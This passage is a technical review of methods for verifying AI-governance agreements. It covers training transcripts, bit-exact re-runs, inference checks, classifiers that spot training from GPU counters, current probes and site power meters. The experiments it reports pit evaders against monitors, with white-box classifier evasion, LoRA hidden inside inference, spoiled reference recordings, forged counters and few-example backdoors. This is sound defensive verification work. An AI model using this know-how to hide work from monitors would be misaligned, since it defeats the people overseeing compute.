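The tolerance δ is necessary because computers store numbers with limited digits and round after nearly every operation, so the order of additions can change the answer. With three significant digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 comes to 100, because each addition rounds back down, but 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) comes to 101. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) explains that a GPU may split a long sum across thousands of parallel lanes and combine the parts in an order specific to that hardware. Chips also differ in whether they round once or twice when they multiply and then add, and in how they treat numbers very close to zero.

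These differences are tiny in a single step, but they build up because each step starts from the weights the previous one produced. According to *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026), two runs of one configuration that differ only in such small effects produce meaningfully different models. A verifier therefore re-runs short segments, where the drift is still small, and accepts a near match.

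The tolerance δ brings back the many-to-one problem. The distance between two sets of weights reduces a huge list of numbers to one, and *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021) points out that several different checkpoints may fall below the same threshold. One rule of thumb from Jia and colleagues sets δ to the average size of a few training updates, so a checkpoint can be wrong by about one update and still pass. A larger δ causes fewer false alarms on honest runs but lets more false transcripts pass. Published work has shown that transcripts under the early schemes could be forged with fewer resources than honest training requires.

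### Repairs, and proof of the training data

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) separates two requirements for a training transcript. A transcript is faithful if its checkpoints could result from training on the declared data. It is unique if the operator can't find a different dataset that would lead to the same final weights through valid training.

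For uniqueness, Choi and colleagues require the operator to commit in advance to the order of the data and the random seed that generates the starting weights. Nobody knows the final weights at that point, so the operator can't tailor the seed or the data order to them. Shavit suggests having the firmware log a hash of the commitment, which would prove that the commitment came before the snapshot. He sees no obvious way to extend this to reinforcement learning, where the model's attempts at a task supply the training data during the run.

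To check faithfulness, Choi and colleagues still re-run some segments, but they divide the error by the distance the weights moved during the segment, so that errors can be compared between segments. They add a test that takes much less computation, based on memorisation. A model does unusually well on examples it has just trained on, and the effect then fades. They measure memorisation of an example as the model's average error on held-out examples minus its error on that example. In tests on GPT-2 and the 70-million- and 1-billion-parameter Pythia models, average memorisation of a segment's data peaked at the checkpoint immediately after that segment. If the operator skipped data it had declared, too many of the declared examples would show no jump in memorisation. The test needs only forward passes on a small sample, so the verifier can apply it to every segment. The checks can add as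 little as 1.3% to the computation of the original run.

The memorisation test covers only the declared examples, so it can't detect extra ones that the operator left out of the transcript. Re-running the segment can detect them if they changed the weights by more than the tolerance. Choi and colleagues accept that any efficient method will almost certainly miss a false dataset that differs from the true one in only a few examples, and they describe their tools as heuristics without a proof of security.

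Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026), in *SciCheck*, measured how well random re-runs catch fabricated work. If a share *x* of the segments is fabricated, the probability that *j* randomly chosen segments include none of them is about (1 − *x*)ʲ. Catching a run with 10% fabricated segments 95% of the time takes 29 re-runs, since 0.9²⁹ is just under 0.05. In their experiments they re-ran ten segments per run:

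| Share of the run fabricated | Runs wrongly accepted |
|---|---|
| 10% | 31–47% |
| 30% | 2–4% |
| 50% | 0% |

Checks that re-ran the declared work rejected between 0 and 4.4% of honest runs, depending on the type of network. Detectors that used only the logged training statistics rated a fabricated run as more suspicious than an honest one at most 56% of the time, when chance would give 50%.

Their results also show that a loose tolerance can let fabricated records pass. On their error scale, 1 means that the logged weights missed the segment's entire movement. For an image-recognition network whose arithmetic was hard to reproduce, the tolerance needed to accept honest runs varied from 0.05 to 0.84. One partly fabricated segment passed with an error of 0.58 because the tolerance in that test was 0.65. The networks had at most 500,000 parameters, and Nguyen and colleagues did not test forgeries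 designed to survive re-execution, so a determined operator with a large model could well evade detection more easily than in these tests.

### Training that repeats bit for bit

If a re-run reproduced every bit, the verifier could set δ to zero and compare hashes. Part of the industry is already moving toward reproducible runs for other reasons, such as debugging. *DASH* (2026) describes deterministic training, in which the same machines always give the same result, as an increasingly standard practice, though it can lower throughput by up to 37.9%. The Chinese company DeepSeek made the training software for its V4 model deterministic from end to end, according to *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core*.

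Most verifiers need results that stay the same across hardware and across ways of dividing the work, because they will have far fewer chips than the operator and perhaps a different model of chip. Splitting a sum over eight chips instead of thousands changes the order of the additions, which can change the result even if each setup is deterministic.

Donaghy and colleagues trained a language model in a way that lets an auditor with a single consumer GPU or an Apple computer replay any step of the cluster's work and obtain the same hash. The model has 1.6 billion parameters and was trained on 400 billion tokens, using 48 H100s for about a month. However many chips share the work, the software keeps the data in the same order, adds numbers in one fixed order everywhere, always rounds in the same way, and generates random numbers from their position in a sequence. Replaying the whole run on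 one machine would take far too long, so they propose that many auditors each certify a few steps.

Training this way ran 5.2 to 6.8 times slower than with ordinary software. Hashing the model's state added about six seconds to steps that otherwise took about 22 seconds on the full cluster, though the researchers expect to remove most of that delay.

Rhyner, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *CertiSum*, found a method with much less overhead for training with 4-bit numbers. A sum that never needs rounding has the same value whatever order its terms are added in. Products of 4-bit numbers have few digits, and in one test 99.2% of the matrix-multiplication results needed no more than the 24 binary digits that the chip's usual 32-bit format can hold. Their software quickly checks whether a result is certain to be exact and recomputes it if not. Over 200 steps with a model of about 8 billion parameters,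 AMD and NVIDIA chips produced identical training states. Compared with the same 4-bit training without this method, each step took 11.8–60.5% longer for larger inputs and up to 77.3% longer for smaller ones.

The two overheads aren't directly comparable, because Donaghy and colleagues measured theirs against 16-bit training. Two hundred steps is also a very short run. Even so, a verifier could now reasonably ask for exact repeatability in a future agreement, at least for 4-bit training. The operator would have to train this way from the start, because re-running an ordinary run later can't make it repeatable.

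### Re-running inference

If an operator declares that its chips were serving a finished model, the verifier can check this too by re-running a sample of the requests. Rounding again makes the results harder to compare. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which a model given the same prompt 1,000 times produced 80 different answers, even though the software always chose the most probable next token.

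Normally the software picks each token partly at random. Karvonen and colleagues have the operator and the verifier use the same random seed, and more than 98% of tokens then match. Where they differ, the verifier measures how far the operator's token fell short of the verifier's choice and averages this over many tokens. Checking takes less computing time than generating, because the verifier can process the whole text in parallel instead of writing it one token at a time.

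With 300 tokens and a false-alarm rate of 1%, this method almost perfectly distinguished the declared model from a copy compressed to 4 bits. Detecting subtler changes took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. With a 30-billion-parameter model, the smallest changes could not be distinguished from the differences that arise from honestly running the model on two generations of NVIDIA GPU. A few thousand tokens were enough to detect them when the verifier used the same hardware and software as the operator.

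Karvonen and colleagues also compared short fingerprints of the model's internal values, which exposed 4-bit compression after two tokens. But these fingerprints show only that the declared model produces those values when it reads that text. An operator could generate the text some other way, run it through the declared model afterwards and get a perfect score.

*TAO* (Yao, Su and colleagues, 2025) limits the room for cheating in another way, by setting a separate tolerance for each operation inside the model. It calculates the worst rounding error that the arithmetic rules allow, and also uses measurements of the errors that occur on four types of GPU. For language models, the limits based on measurements were 100 to 1,000 times tighter than the worst-case limits. In tests, none of the attacks designed to stay within the measured limits changed the model's answer, and the limits caused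 no false alarms. With the worst-case limits alone, up to 2.4% of attacks succeeded. The method slowed an 8-billion-parameter model by 0.3%, not counting the time for the re-run. If the two sides disagree, they narrow the dispute down to a single operation, which takes little work to judge.

Inference can also be repeated exactly. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) describes software that gave bit-identical outputs over 1,000 runs, at first reducing throughput by 61.5% and later by about 34%. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) reports identical results on three generations of NVIDIA GPU for a model's linear layers, which are its main matrix multiplications. Developers have a commercial reason to want exact repetition. In reinforcement learning, one program generates text and another trains on it, and *Deterministic Inference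 across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) explains that numerical differences between the two can significantly affect training.

### What a match proves

A successful re-run proves that training from the declared starting weights, with the declared data and settings, could have produced the recorded weights. If the operator also committed to the seed and the data order in advance, and could not predict when the firmware would take its snapshot, the re-run is good evidence that the chip did that work.

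A matching re-run of a declared job is not evidence that the chip did nothing else, because even an honest transcript of that job contains nothing about a second job the operator never declared. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, therefore combine re-runs with compute accounting, which checks that the declared jobs add up to everything the data centre did. Re-runs help with this by showing how many operations the declared work should take and, with a power meter, how much energy it should use. Baker and colleagues also list detecting code and data designed to pass a partial re-run as an unsolved problem.

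Random snapshots partly close the gap, because they capture whatever model is in memory, declared or not. If each chip has a snapshot taken once every ten days on average, it has about a 90% chance of completing a day of undeclared work without one. A run of 10²⁵ operations is much harder to hide, because on the chips in the worked example it would produce about 11,600 snapshots, and the operator would need a convincing false transcript for each one that the verifier examined.

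A match also does not prove that the operator described the data truthfully, because a re-run on the same misdescribed data will match too. An agreement could let the verifier search the files inside the trusted cluster, so the operator would not have to hand them over. Small additions remain the hardest to find. Donaghy and colleagues note that a few examples are enough to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a particular trigger. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that their ten re-runs would include any given segment only 1.5–12% of the time.

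## Experiments that classify work from the chip's own counters

Re-running declared work can't reveal a job that the operator never declared. A verifier could instead monitor each chip's behavior and judge whether it is training a model. The hourly entry described earlier gives only totals, which are too coarse for this, but a chip can also report how its activity varies from second to second. In June 2026, Rahman and Tajdari published a systematic test of how well such readings separate training from other work, with and without attempts at concealment.

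### Nine counters, read once a second

The monitor read nine counters that NVIDIA's management software provides on all the company's GPUs since the Pascal generation of 2016. These are the shares of time that the processor and the memory are busy, the amount of memory in use, the power draw, the temperature, the clock speeds of the processor and the memory, and the rates at which data enter and leave the chip over its connection to the host. Reading each counter once a second produces 32,400 numbers per chip per hour. Taking the readings does not measurably slow the chip or require access to a model's weights, training data or code.

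Much of the useful information is in the timing, because training repeats a cycle of passes and updates, so power and memory use can rise and fall in a pattern that doesn't show up in totals. Rahman and Tajdari tested whether a simpler measure could identify training. They used arithmetic intensity, the number of operations a chip performs for each byte it moves to or from memory (1.44×10¹⁸ / 4×10¹⁵ = 360 in the example entry). On an H100, they tried 286 set-ups that did no training, and 101 of them, or 35.3%, fell within training's range. Some language models reading a prompt matched training almost exactly. They chose these set-ups as difficult cases, so the share in ordinary use would differ, but the ratio alone clearly can't reliably distinguish training from other work.

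They then collected 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, from a laptop's graphics chip to NVIDIA's B200 data-centre GPU, with up to eight GPUs working together in one server. Training accounted for 867 of the runs, and 421 of those were disguised. Another 352 runs were inference, and the remaining 185 included scientific simulations, cryptocurrency mining, video rendering and idle chips. The runs averaged under three minutes.

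For each 30-second window, their software calculated 166 features, such as the average power, how much the power fluctuated, and how closely it resembled its own values a few seconds earlier. A random forest, made up of 400 decision trees, then classified the window. Each tree puts the features through a series of yes-or-no tests learned from its own random sample of labelled examples. The forest combines the trees' results into a probability that the window shows training. The verifier can choose how high this probability must be for the software to flag the window.

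Rahman and Tajdari repeatedly trained the forest on four-fifths of the runs and tested it on the rest. It classified 98.2% of windows correctly. It recognised 98.9% of the windows in which the chip was training a model (its recall) and wrongly flagged 3.06% of the windows of permitted work. These results cover nearly all the runs, including the disguised ones, but when the forest was tested on a disguised run, it had usually been trained on others with the same disguise.

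The method also worked on unfamiliar hardware. When each of nine GPU models was left out of the training data in turn, the classifier's accuracy on the missing model was 100% for eight of them and above 99% for the B200. But a classifier trained on a single consumer GPU often scored below 50% on data-centre chips, so a verifier would need training examples from a range of hardware.

### Five rounds between evader and monitor

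Rahman and Tajdari then worked in rounds. In each round, they devised new ways to disguise training, measured how often the existing classifier detected it, and retrained the classifier. They finished with 20 families of evasion, each consisting of one technique and its variants.

| Round | Class of evasion | Detection by the existing classifier | Detection after retraining on other evasions only |
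|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Changing how busy the chip appears | 6–96% | 59–100% |
| 2 | Using less memory or imitating other programs | 20–95% | 80–100% |
| 3 | Passing training off as inference | 48–57% | 87–100% |
| 4 | Combinations of techniques on one GPU | 83–100% | 98–100% |
| 4 | Disguised training across several GPUs | 71–100% | 99.6–100% |
| 5 | Evasions designed with knowledge of the classifier | 6–100% | 43–87% |

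Once they retrained the classifier on examples of an evasion, it detected that evasion 100% of the time, in every round.

In the fifth round the evader could examine the classifier's internal workings (a white-box attack). The best evasions escaped the existing classifier 94% of the time. Rahman and Tajdari call this "a disaster scenario for governance" and compare it to a developer infiltrating the regulator and stealing the classifier.

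Under an international agreement, though, operators may well have routine access to the classifier without needing to steal it, because states that distrust one another would want to inspect any software that could be used to accuse them of cheating. For a treaty, 43–87% is therefore a better guide than the results of the earlier rounds. A cloud company that monitors its own tenants is in a stronger position because it can keep its classifier secret.

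### Holding back one evasion at a time

Perfect detection of known evasions does not reliably predict performance in practice, because an operator would avoid any evasion that the verifier had probably trained on. The last column of the table therefore comes from leave-one-strategy-out testing. For each family of evasions, Rahman and Tajdari trained the classifier on ordinary work and the other families, then tested it on the family they had held back, which stands in for a method that nobody has published yet.

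Average detection in these tests was 95.2% for the 18 families designed without knowledge of the classifier and 92.2% for all 20. These averages weight every family equally, but an operator would choose whichever worked best. Five families were detected less than 90% of the time. Two of them changed how busy the chip appeared (59.1% and 80.4%), one mixed training with inference (87.3%), and the other two were the white-box families (87.4% and 42.6%).

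The family with the lowest rate used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves a model's original weights fixed and trains a small set of added ones. Developers use LoRA to adapt finished models, and it cannot readily replace training a frontier model from scratch. The low rate therefore matters more for a rule against modifying existing models than for a rule against very large training runs.

Even the held-back tests probably overstate how well the classifier works. The same two researchers designed all 20 families, several of which belong to the same class, so the classifier had often trained on a family similar to the one it was tested on. They also added features in response to particular evasions, so the test was not completely blind even though the runs were held back. All their evasions used PyTorch, a standard programming framework for AI. They did not test an operator that writes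 its own low-level GPU code, as a leading AI company easily could.

The multi-GPU results are the most relevant to large training runs. Rahman and Tajdari tested four families of evasion on several GPUs and detected each at least 99.6% of the time. They attribute part of this success to the traffic between GPUs. Chips that train one model together have to exchange data at regular points in the training cycle, which gives the operator more activity to disguise. However, none of the nine counters measures traffic on the fast links between GPUs, so the classifier must have relied on the traffic's indirect effects on those counters.

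These tests involved at most eight GPUs in one server, while a reportable run would use thousands of GPUs in many servers. Rahman and Tajdari think training will remain distinctive at that scale because it needs so much communication, which is plausible but untested. Proposals to catch customers who split a run among several cloud companies also assume that each company can recognise the training on its own chips.

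### How many flags are right

Suppose a verifier checks 100,000 chips, of which 1% are training and the rest are doing permitted work. With 98.9% recall, the check flags 989 of the 1,000 training chips. With a false-alarm rate of 3.06%, it also flags 3,029 of the other 99,000. About a quarter of the 4,018 flagged chips are actually training.

In Rahman and Tajdari's data, 97.4% of flags were right, because more than half of the windows came from training. That share is much lower when training is rare. At a site with no training, the classifier would still raise 3,060 false flags per check.

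A flag still raises the chance that a given chip is training from one in a hundred to about one in four. That helps a verifier decide where to look first, for instance which declared jobs to re-run, but it doesn't justify an accusation.

Repeated checks can help a lot if the verifier combines them sensibly. An hour contains 120 windows of 30 seconds. If errors were independent and a single flag were enough to mark a chip as suspicious, about 98% of the permitted chips would be marked within the hour (1 − 0.9694¹²⁰). If the verifier instead acted only when a chip failed two checks in a row, it would flag 978 training chips and about 93 others, so 91% of the flagged chips would be training. Requiring three failures in a row would reduce those numbers to 967 and 3.

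But the errors may not be independent. A chip often runs one program for hours, and a program that resembles training in one window will probably resemble it in the next. In the worst case, the same 3,029 chips fail every check, and after a month of monitoring still only a quarter of the flags are correct.

The evidence on this point is mixed. Lengthening the window from 15 seconds to two minutes left accuracy between 98.2% and 99.0%. Random noise should largely average out over a longer window, so the steady accuracy suggests many errors come from the work itself. But Rahman and Tajdari report 100% accuracy on new, undisguised runs when the training data included the same GPU model. That would fit a false-alarm rate of 3.06% if most of the errors were stray windows in runs the classifier otherwise got right.

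As with the monthly checks discussed earlier, missed detections may not be independent. If they were, ten checks that each had a 43% chance of exposing a disguise would together expose it 99.6% of the time.

The false-alarm rate at a working data centre could also differ a lot from 3.06%. Rahman and Tajdari acknowledge that their permitted work did not include inference for many users at once, which is a large part of what commercial AI data centres do. If recall stayed the same, 77% of the flags in the example would be right at a false-alarm rate of 0.3%, and 9% at a rate of 10%. A verifier would have to measure the rate on each site's ordinary work before interpreting a flag.

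### The energy argument

Rahman and Tajdari conclude that the defender has a structural advantage, partly because of physics. Training on a token uses roughly three times the energy of inference on it because of the backward pass. An evader can shift this energy use around or train less, but can't avoid it without giving up the weight updates. Rahman and Tajdari therefore expect energy to become a more important clue as evaders learn to defeat the other clues.

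The three-to-one ratio holds for each token, but the verifier does not see how many tokens the chip processed. As with the operation count in the earlier example, the same energy fits a given number of training tokens or three times as many inference tokens. Training also does not triple the chip's power draw, because the chip has a maximum power. A chip already working near that limit processes training tokens about a third as fast as inference tokens.

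Average power often differs between training and inference. Rahman and Tajdari cite measurements from Microsoft's data centres in which inference drew less power than training. One reason is that a chip generating text one token at a time spends much of its time waiting for memory. A chip processing long documents waits less and can be as busy as one that is training a model, so high power alone does not show that a chip is training.

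The classifier that Rahman and Tajdari propose for actual use does not rely on the level of power to separate training from inference either. Its first stage uses all the features to decide whether the work is AI. For the second stage, which separates training from inference, they removed the absolute levels of power, memory use and clock speed so that the classifier would not depend on particular models or chips, and so that an evader could not escape by matching the levels typical of inference. This stage relies on how the readings change over time. The energy the backward pass uses does not determine that pattern, so an operator has some freedom to alter it.

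Energy makes hiding training more expensive. Suppose an operator devotes one-tenth of each chip's operations to training and uses the rest for inference as cover. A run that would have occupied 1,000 chips now needs 10,000, or ten times as long. If the inference has no other purpose, nine-tenths of the computing is wasted. Rahman and Tajdari judge such trade-offs unviable for frontier models, though they leave measuring the performance penalty of white-box evasion to future work. But a company with millions of customers has to run inference anyway and earns money from it, so the main drawbacks of hiding training there are delay and the inconvenience of switching between jobs.

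The verifier can also keep the readings, an advantage that does not depend on energy. At two bytes each, the readings from 100,000 chips take up about 57 terabytes a year, which is cheap to store. In every round of the experiment, new evasions at least partly succeeded at first but failed once the classifier had trained on examples of them. A verifier that learns of an evasion next year could retrain its classifier and apply it to this year's records. An operator that cheats only when it expects to stay undetected would have to consider future classifiers as well as the present one.

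### More detailed counters

The nine counters are a small part of what a GPU can measure. *Wave* (Xu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) uses 24 more detailed counters, which the chip reports separately for each kernel, a small program that performs one step such as a matrix multiplication. *Wave* checks claims about the size of a model that is running inference, but doesn't separate training from inference. A customer might want this check to confirm that a cloud company has not substituted a smaller, cheaper model, and a regulator might want it to enforce a maximum size.

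The software searches for a model that would violate the claim and still produce the recorded counts, and accepts the claim if it finds none. It in effect tests whether the identified set contains a violation, for this narrow question. Xu and colleagues tested it on three types of GPU with claimed limits 25% above or below the true size, and against an operator that splits a model's layers into smaller pieces. Rahman and Tajdari give its accuracy as 87–93%, but that figure isn't comparable with the accuracy of their own system because the two systems answer different questions.

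Wave collects its counts with NVIDIA's profiler, a tool for debugging and tuning programs. According to Rahman and Tajdari, profiling adds 1,200–5,300% to the running time, so an hour's work takes between 13 and 54 hours. A verifier could instead profile only 0.1% of the work, which would lengthen the total running time by 1.2–5.3%, but the operator would notice the slowdown and could avoid prohibited work until it ended.

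Dedicated hardware could make detailed counting faster. *ShadowScope* (Almusaddar, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proposes building extra counters and a checking unit into the GPU to run alongside each kernel, with minimal estimated slowdown. The design is meant to detect interference with a program by comparing the counts with those from a trusted run, but a verifier might be able to use the same circuits. Manufacturers would have to add them to new chips, whereas existing chips already have the nine counters.

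Rahman and Tajdari describe their results as a lower bound, since a monitor with more information should do at least as well. This is reasonable for the evasions they tested, but the detection rate could be lower against better ones.

### Conditions for trusting the readings

All these detection rates hold only if the readings are genuine, so the hardware has to protect both the counters and the channel to the verifier. Rahman and Tajdari also want the chip to tie its signed readings to a fresh request from the verifier, so that the operator can't replay readings from a permitted job. The chip or host must also attest the monitoring software, including the classifier, because the operator could otherwise install a version that labels everything as inference.

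A cloud company that monitors a tenant already nearly meets these conditions, because the tenant does not control the host. An operator that owns its chips does control the host, and Monfared and colleagues report that it could forge the counters on current GPUs. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* points out that even a better classifier could not detect such forged readings, and proposes measuring the chip's current with a sensor that belongs to the verifier.

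## Experiments with current and power sensors outside the chip

A verifier could guard against forged counters by measuring the chip's electric current with its own instrument. The operator can't avoid producing this signal, because every operation on the chip uses current, which rises and falls with the work. Security researchers call such a physical trace a side channel and have mostly studied it as a means of attack. Some have used it to recover the structure and weights of neural networks.

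### A sensor the operator does not control

Baker and colleagues consider keeping the hardware that does AI work separate from the hardware that checks it. Designers have to trade a chip's built-in security features against its speed, and engineers usually can't repair a flaw in the circuits after manufacture. Replacing four million H100s would cost about $120 billion. A sensor on a power cable, by contrast, can be simple and come from a supply chain the verifier trusts, and technicians can add it to existing servers.

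The operator has reason to distrust the sensor, since a device that can reveal training might also reveal a model's design. Baker and colleagues suggest that both sides agree on a simple, published sensor design, that the operator take apart a random sample of the sensors, and that the sensors have no internet connection. Inspectors would read the logs on site under the operator's supervision, as nuclear inspectors do. The verifier needs tamper-evident casings, and may need to look for hidden power cables and unmetered generators.

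Precision depends on where the sensor is placed. A few standard electricity meters can cover a whole data centre, but their readings combine the power used by all the chips, the cooling equipment and the network. A sensor on each chip gives a much cleaner signal, though a large site would need thousands of them and might have to alter its servers.

An external power measurement can also look quite different from the chip's own reading. Heidelberg University's *System-Level Power Profiling for AI Workloads at ESAIL* measured a GPU with both the manufacturer's sensor and an external instrument while it trained a small image-recognition network. The sensor's trace was full of brief spikes, while the external instrument's was comparatively smooth. A verifier therefore can't assume that a classifier built for one kind of reading will work on the other.

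### A current probe on one chip

In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp tested a single H200, a data-centre GPU from NVIDIA. They clamped a probe around the cables that supply the card and read it about ten million times a second. The probe is a coil that responds to the magnetic field of a changing current. The coil doesn't register a steady current, so it shows how the chip's power use fluctuates but not how much power the chip uses.

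They recorded 930 five-second traces of ordinary work. Of these, 680 came from 17 language models with 4 to 21 billion parameters, each of which ran inference and three kinds of training ten times. The other 250 came from 25 kinds of non-AI activity, such as sorting numbers or sitting idle.

A two-stage random forest like Rahman and Tajdari's sorted the traces into training, inference and non-AI work. It used 30 features, most of which describe how the signal's strength is spread across frequencies. It correctly classified 97% of traces from models absent from its training data, compared with 55% for guessing "training" every time.

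The optimizer update is the most recognisable part of training. Gargiulo and Kulp expect the chip to spend much of this step waiting for memory, so it briefly draws less current. The update is nearly invisible in a total operation count but clear in a trace over time. Almost all the signal lay below 20 kHz, and accuracy was still about 95% when they reduced the number of readings 256-fold, so a cheaper instrument would probably be enough.

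They then recorded another 680 traces of training in disguise, using four classes of evasion.

| Class of evasion | Training throughput lost | Detection after training on ordinary work only | Detection after training on the other three classes too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reshaping the optimizer update | 28–56% | 100% | 100% |
| Slowing the work down | 39–42% | 74–92% | 100% |
| Mixing training with inference | 48–56% | 80–100% | 99–100% |
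| Mixing LoRA with inference | 34–69% | 30–74% | 48–88% |

The detection figures are 95% confidence intervals across the seventeen models, and the costs come from four of them. The hardest class to detect resembles the one Rahman and Tajdari detected least often, at 43%. LoRA changes few weights, so its update is short and barely affects features calculated over a whole five-second trace.

Gargiulo and Kulp therefore added a rule to detect the update itself. If the forest labels a trace as inference but the trace contains a brief, deep dip in current at mostly low frequencies, the rule relabels it as training. Detection of the hardest class rose to 98–100%. They set the rule's threshold so that it relabelled none of the permitted traces, so it could not add false alarms on those traces. When they set the threshold on some traces and tested it on others, the rule added some false alarms. They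 introduced the rule in response to this class of disguise and did not test disguises designed to defeat it.

Every training trace contained at least one complete update, whereas five seconds of a very large run might contain none. The inference traces covered only the reading of prompts, not the generation of text. This made inference harder to distinguish from training, since reading prompts uses a chip much as training does, but it left out a large part of what commercial services do. All the traces came from one card, so the 97% figure is weak evidence about other types of chip.

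### Learning only the declared work

A classifier that learns from examples of training may miss training disguised in a way those examples don't cover. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart discuss an alternative in which the verifier gets temporary access to the operator's systems, records the physical signature of each permitted job, and later flags anything that departs from those signatures. To avoid being flagged, hidden training has to look like a particular declared job, which is harder than just not looking like training.

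*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested this signature check with the same types of chip and probe. The declaration covered a small, 168-million-parameter language model while it read prompts, generated text or sat idle. Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of current in all, some of it during undisguised training, non-AI work and five classes of disguised training.

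The detector was an isolation forest, a set of decision trees that split the data at random. It gives higher scores to five-second windows that take fewer splits to separate from the rest, because unusual windows separate quickly. Kimpson built the forest using only recordings of declared work. He then used further recordings of declared work to set the threshold at the score that 5% of their windows exceeded.

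The check flagged at least 99.9% of the windows in every class of disguised training, although the forest was fitted without any examples of training. On a day held back for testing, it wrongly flagged 0.6% of text-generation windows and 0.1% of idle windows.

Kimpson also ran the check as a continuous monitor that raised an alarm when three of five successive windows exceeded the threshold. On the test day, it detected all 188 usable episodes in which training alternated with declared inference. The episodes lasted from five seconds to four minutes. An alarm was already active when 47 of them began, and the median delay for the rest was three seconds.

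The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. At that rate, a site with 100,000 chips would have about 11,000 false alarms an hour. The rate for a busy chip is very uncertain, because the tested chip was idle for all but 28.5 minutes. The monitor raised no false alarms during those 28.5 minutes of text generation, but that result is statistically compatible with a rate of up to about six an hour. The scores for declared and undeclared work also overlapped slightly, with declared windows scoring between 0.39 and 0.68 and undeclared work between 0.66 and 0.71.

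A conventional classifier did nearly as well when Kimpson trained it on examples of both declared work and training from the same chip. Two classifiers built from Gargiulo and Kulp's published recordings were less reliable. The first had learned only from ordinary work, and it missed every window of one recording in which training ran alongside inference. The second had also learned from disguised training, to make it harder to evade. It detected the training in that recording, but it also flagged every window of prompt reading, which is permitted work, as training. Neither classifier gave any warning of these errors. The comparison is imperfect because Kimpson's version of the method reached only 91% accuracy on the original recordings.

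### When the reference recording is wrong

Kimpson calls the recordings of declared work the "reference". The verifier must make them on the operator's own chips, so the operator could spoil them. Honest inspectors may also leave something out.

If the inspectors record a chip generating text but forget to record it idle, the forest classifies idling as anomalous. In Kimpson's test, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of the idle time. Such a monitor is useless, but the verifier can easily see the problem and go back to record the chip idling.

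In a silent failure, the monitor misses hidden training and raises no alarm on declared work. Kimpson produced one by leaving idle recordings out of the forest's training data but keeping them in the data used to set the threshold. The idle windows scored high, which raised the threshold from 0.629 to 0.786, above the scores for hidden training. The monitor missed all 188 episodes, and to the verifier it would have looked like a working monitor on an honest operator's chips.

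An operator could cause a silent failure on purpose by training during the recording that sets the threshold. The threshold is the score that 5% of the recorded windows exceed, so if about 5% of those windows contain training, it rises to the level of training. In Kimpson's data, this hid the best-disguised run completely. If the recordings used to build the forest contain training, the problem is different: training then scores as normal. When training made up 7% of those recordings, the monitor flagged no ordinary full training, though it still flagged LoRA.

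The verifier therefore has to witness the recording, which means controlling what the chip runs during it. Kimpson compares this with proposals for verifying nuclear disarmament in which inspectors check each warhead against a template, where the hard part is showing that the template was made from a real warhead. Kimpson's reference came from honest runs, so the experiment does not show how to witness a recording in a hostile operator's data centre.

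The verifier also needs to test the monitor on work it knows to be training. The monitor with the raised threshold of 0.786 flagged only 0.17% of known training, so a single test would have exposed it. But testing only with undisguised training can give false reassurance. When training in the reference had raised the threshold just enough to hide the best-disguised run, the monitor still flagged more than 99.6% of undisguised training. The verifier therefore needs disguised examples for testing, even though the check doesn't need them for learning. This reduces the method's advantage somewhat, because a verifier can only test with disguises it has thought of.

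A reference also has to cover enough time. When Kimpson built one from about four minutes of text generation, it flagged 11% of the rest of that recording and 29% of text generation on other days. The full reference, which covered several days, flagged 5 of 850 windows over five days, though some of those windows were part of the reference. A company that serves many models under changing demand would have far more to record, and Kimpson did not test how the work of recording grows.

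### One meter for a whole site

Operators may refuse to have a probe on every chip. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) investigated whether a single meter on a site's power supply could detect a large training run. They had no power recordings from a real site running many GPUs, so all their detection rates come from simulated recordings.

When many chips train one model together, they all compute at the same time and then exchange gradients. In the published measurements behind the simulation, this cycle repeats about once a second, and power draw falls by about 30% during the exchange. Simulated inference has no such cycle, because requests join and leave the queue continually. The cycle comes from many chips acting together, and on a single A100, an older NVIDIA GPU, it changed power draw by only about 0.4%.

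The rhythm also wanders. Each cycle waits for the slowest chip, and overheating or a congested network can slow a chip for hours. A test for a fixed frequency detected 98% of perfectly steady runs but only 59% once the frequency drifted slightly. Kimpson and colleagues therefore borrowed a method from sonar that follows a moving frequency. It divides five minutes of readings into 36 overlapping frames, measures the power at 23 frequencies in each frame, and finds the path through the frames with the highest score

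*V* = (1/36) × [Σ *L*(*k*ⱼ, *j*) − Σ |*k*ⱼ − *k*ⱼ₋₁|].

Here *k*ⱼ is the path's position among the 23 frequencies in frame *j*. *L* is the logarithm of the power at that frequency, relative to the frame's median. The second sum penalises jumps, so a path that just follows the strongest noise in every frame doesn't score well.

With the false-alarm rate set at 1% of five-minute windows, this tracker detected at least 96% of undisguised runs. The meter needs to take at least two readings a second, each averaging the power over no more than half a second. With one reading a second, detection fell to 33%.

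Kimpson and colleagues then tried eight classes of concealment, including irregular timing and mixing training with other work. The tracker detected at least 95% of windows in 43 of the 46 variations. Only extreme variation in the amount of work per cycle hid most windows, with one form hiding 55% and another 73%.

Neither form slowed the chips down, but both made training less efficient. Under a standard approximation, an update based on a batch of *B* examples makes a fraction *B*/(*B* + *N*) of the progress possible with unlimited data, where *N* reflects how noisy the gradients are. Two batches of size *N* therefore give ½ + ½ = 1 unit of progress, while batches of 0.2*N* and 1.8*N* give only 0.17 + 0.64 = 0.81 from the same amount of data.

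They trained a model with 30 million parameters to measure how much extra computing each form of disguise needed. The form that hid 55% of windows needed 267% more computing than normal training to reach the same error. The form that hid 73% needed only 93% more, or 81% more after they retuned the training settings for it.

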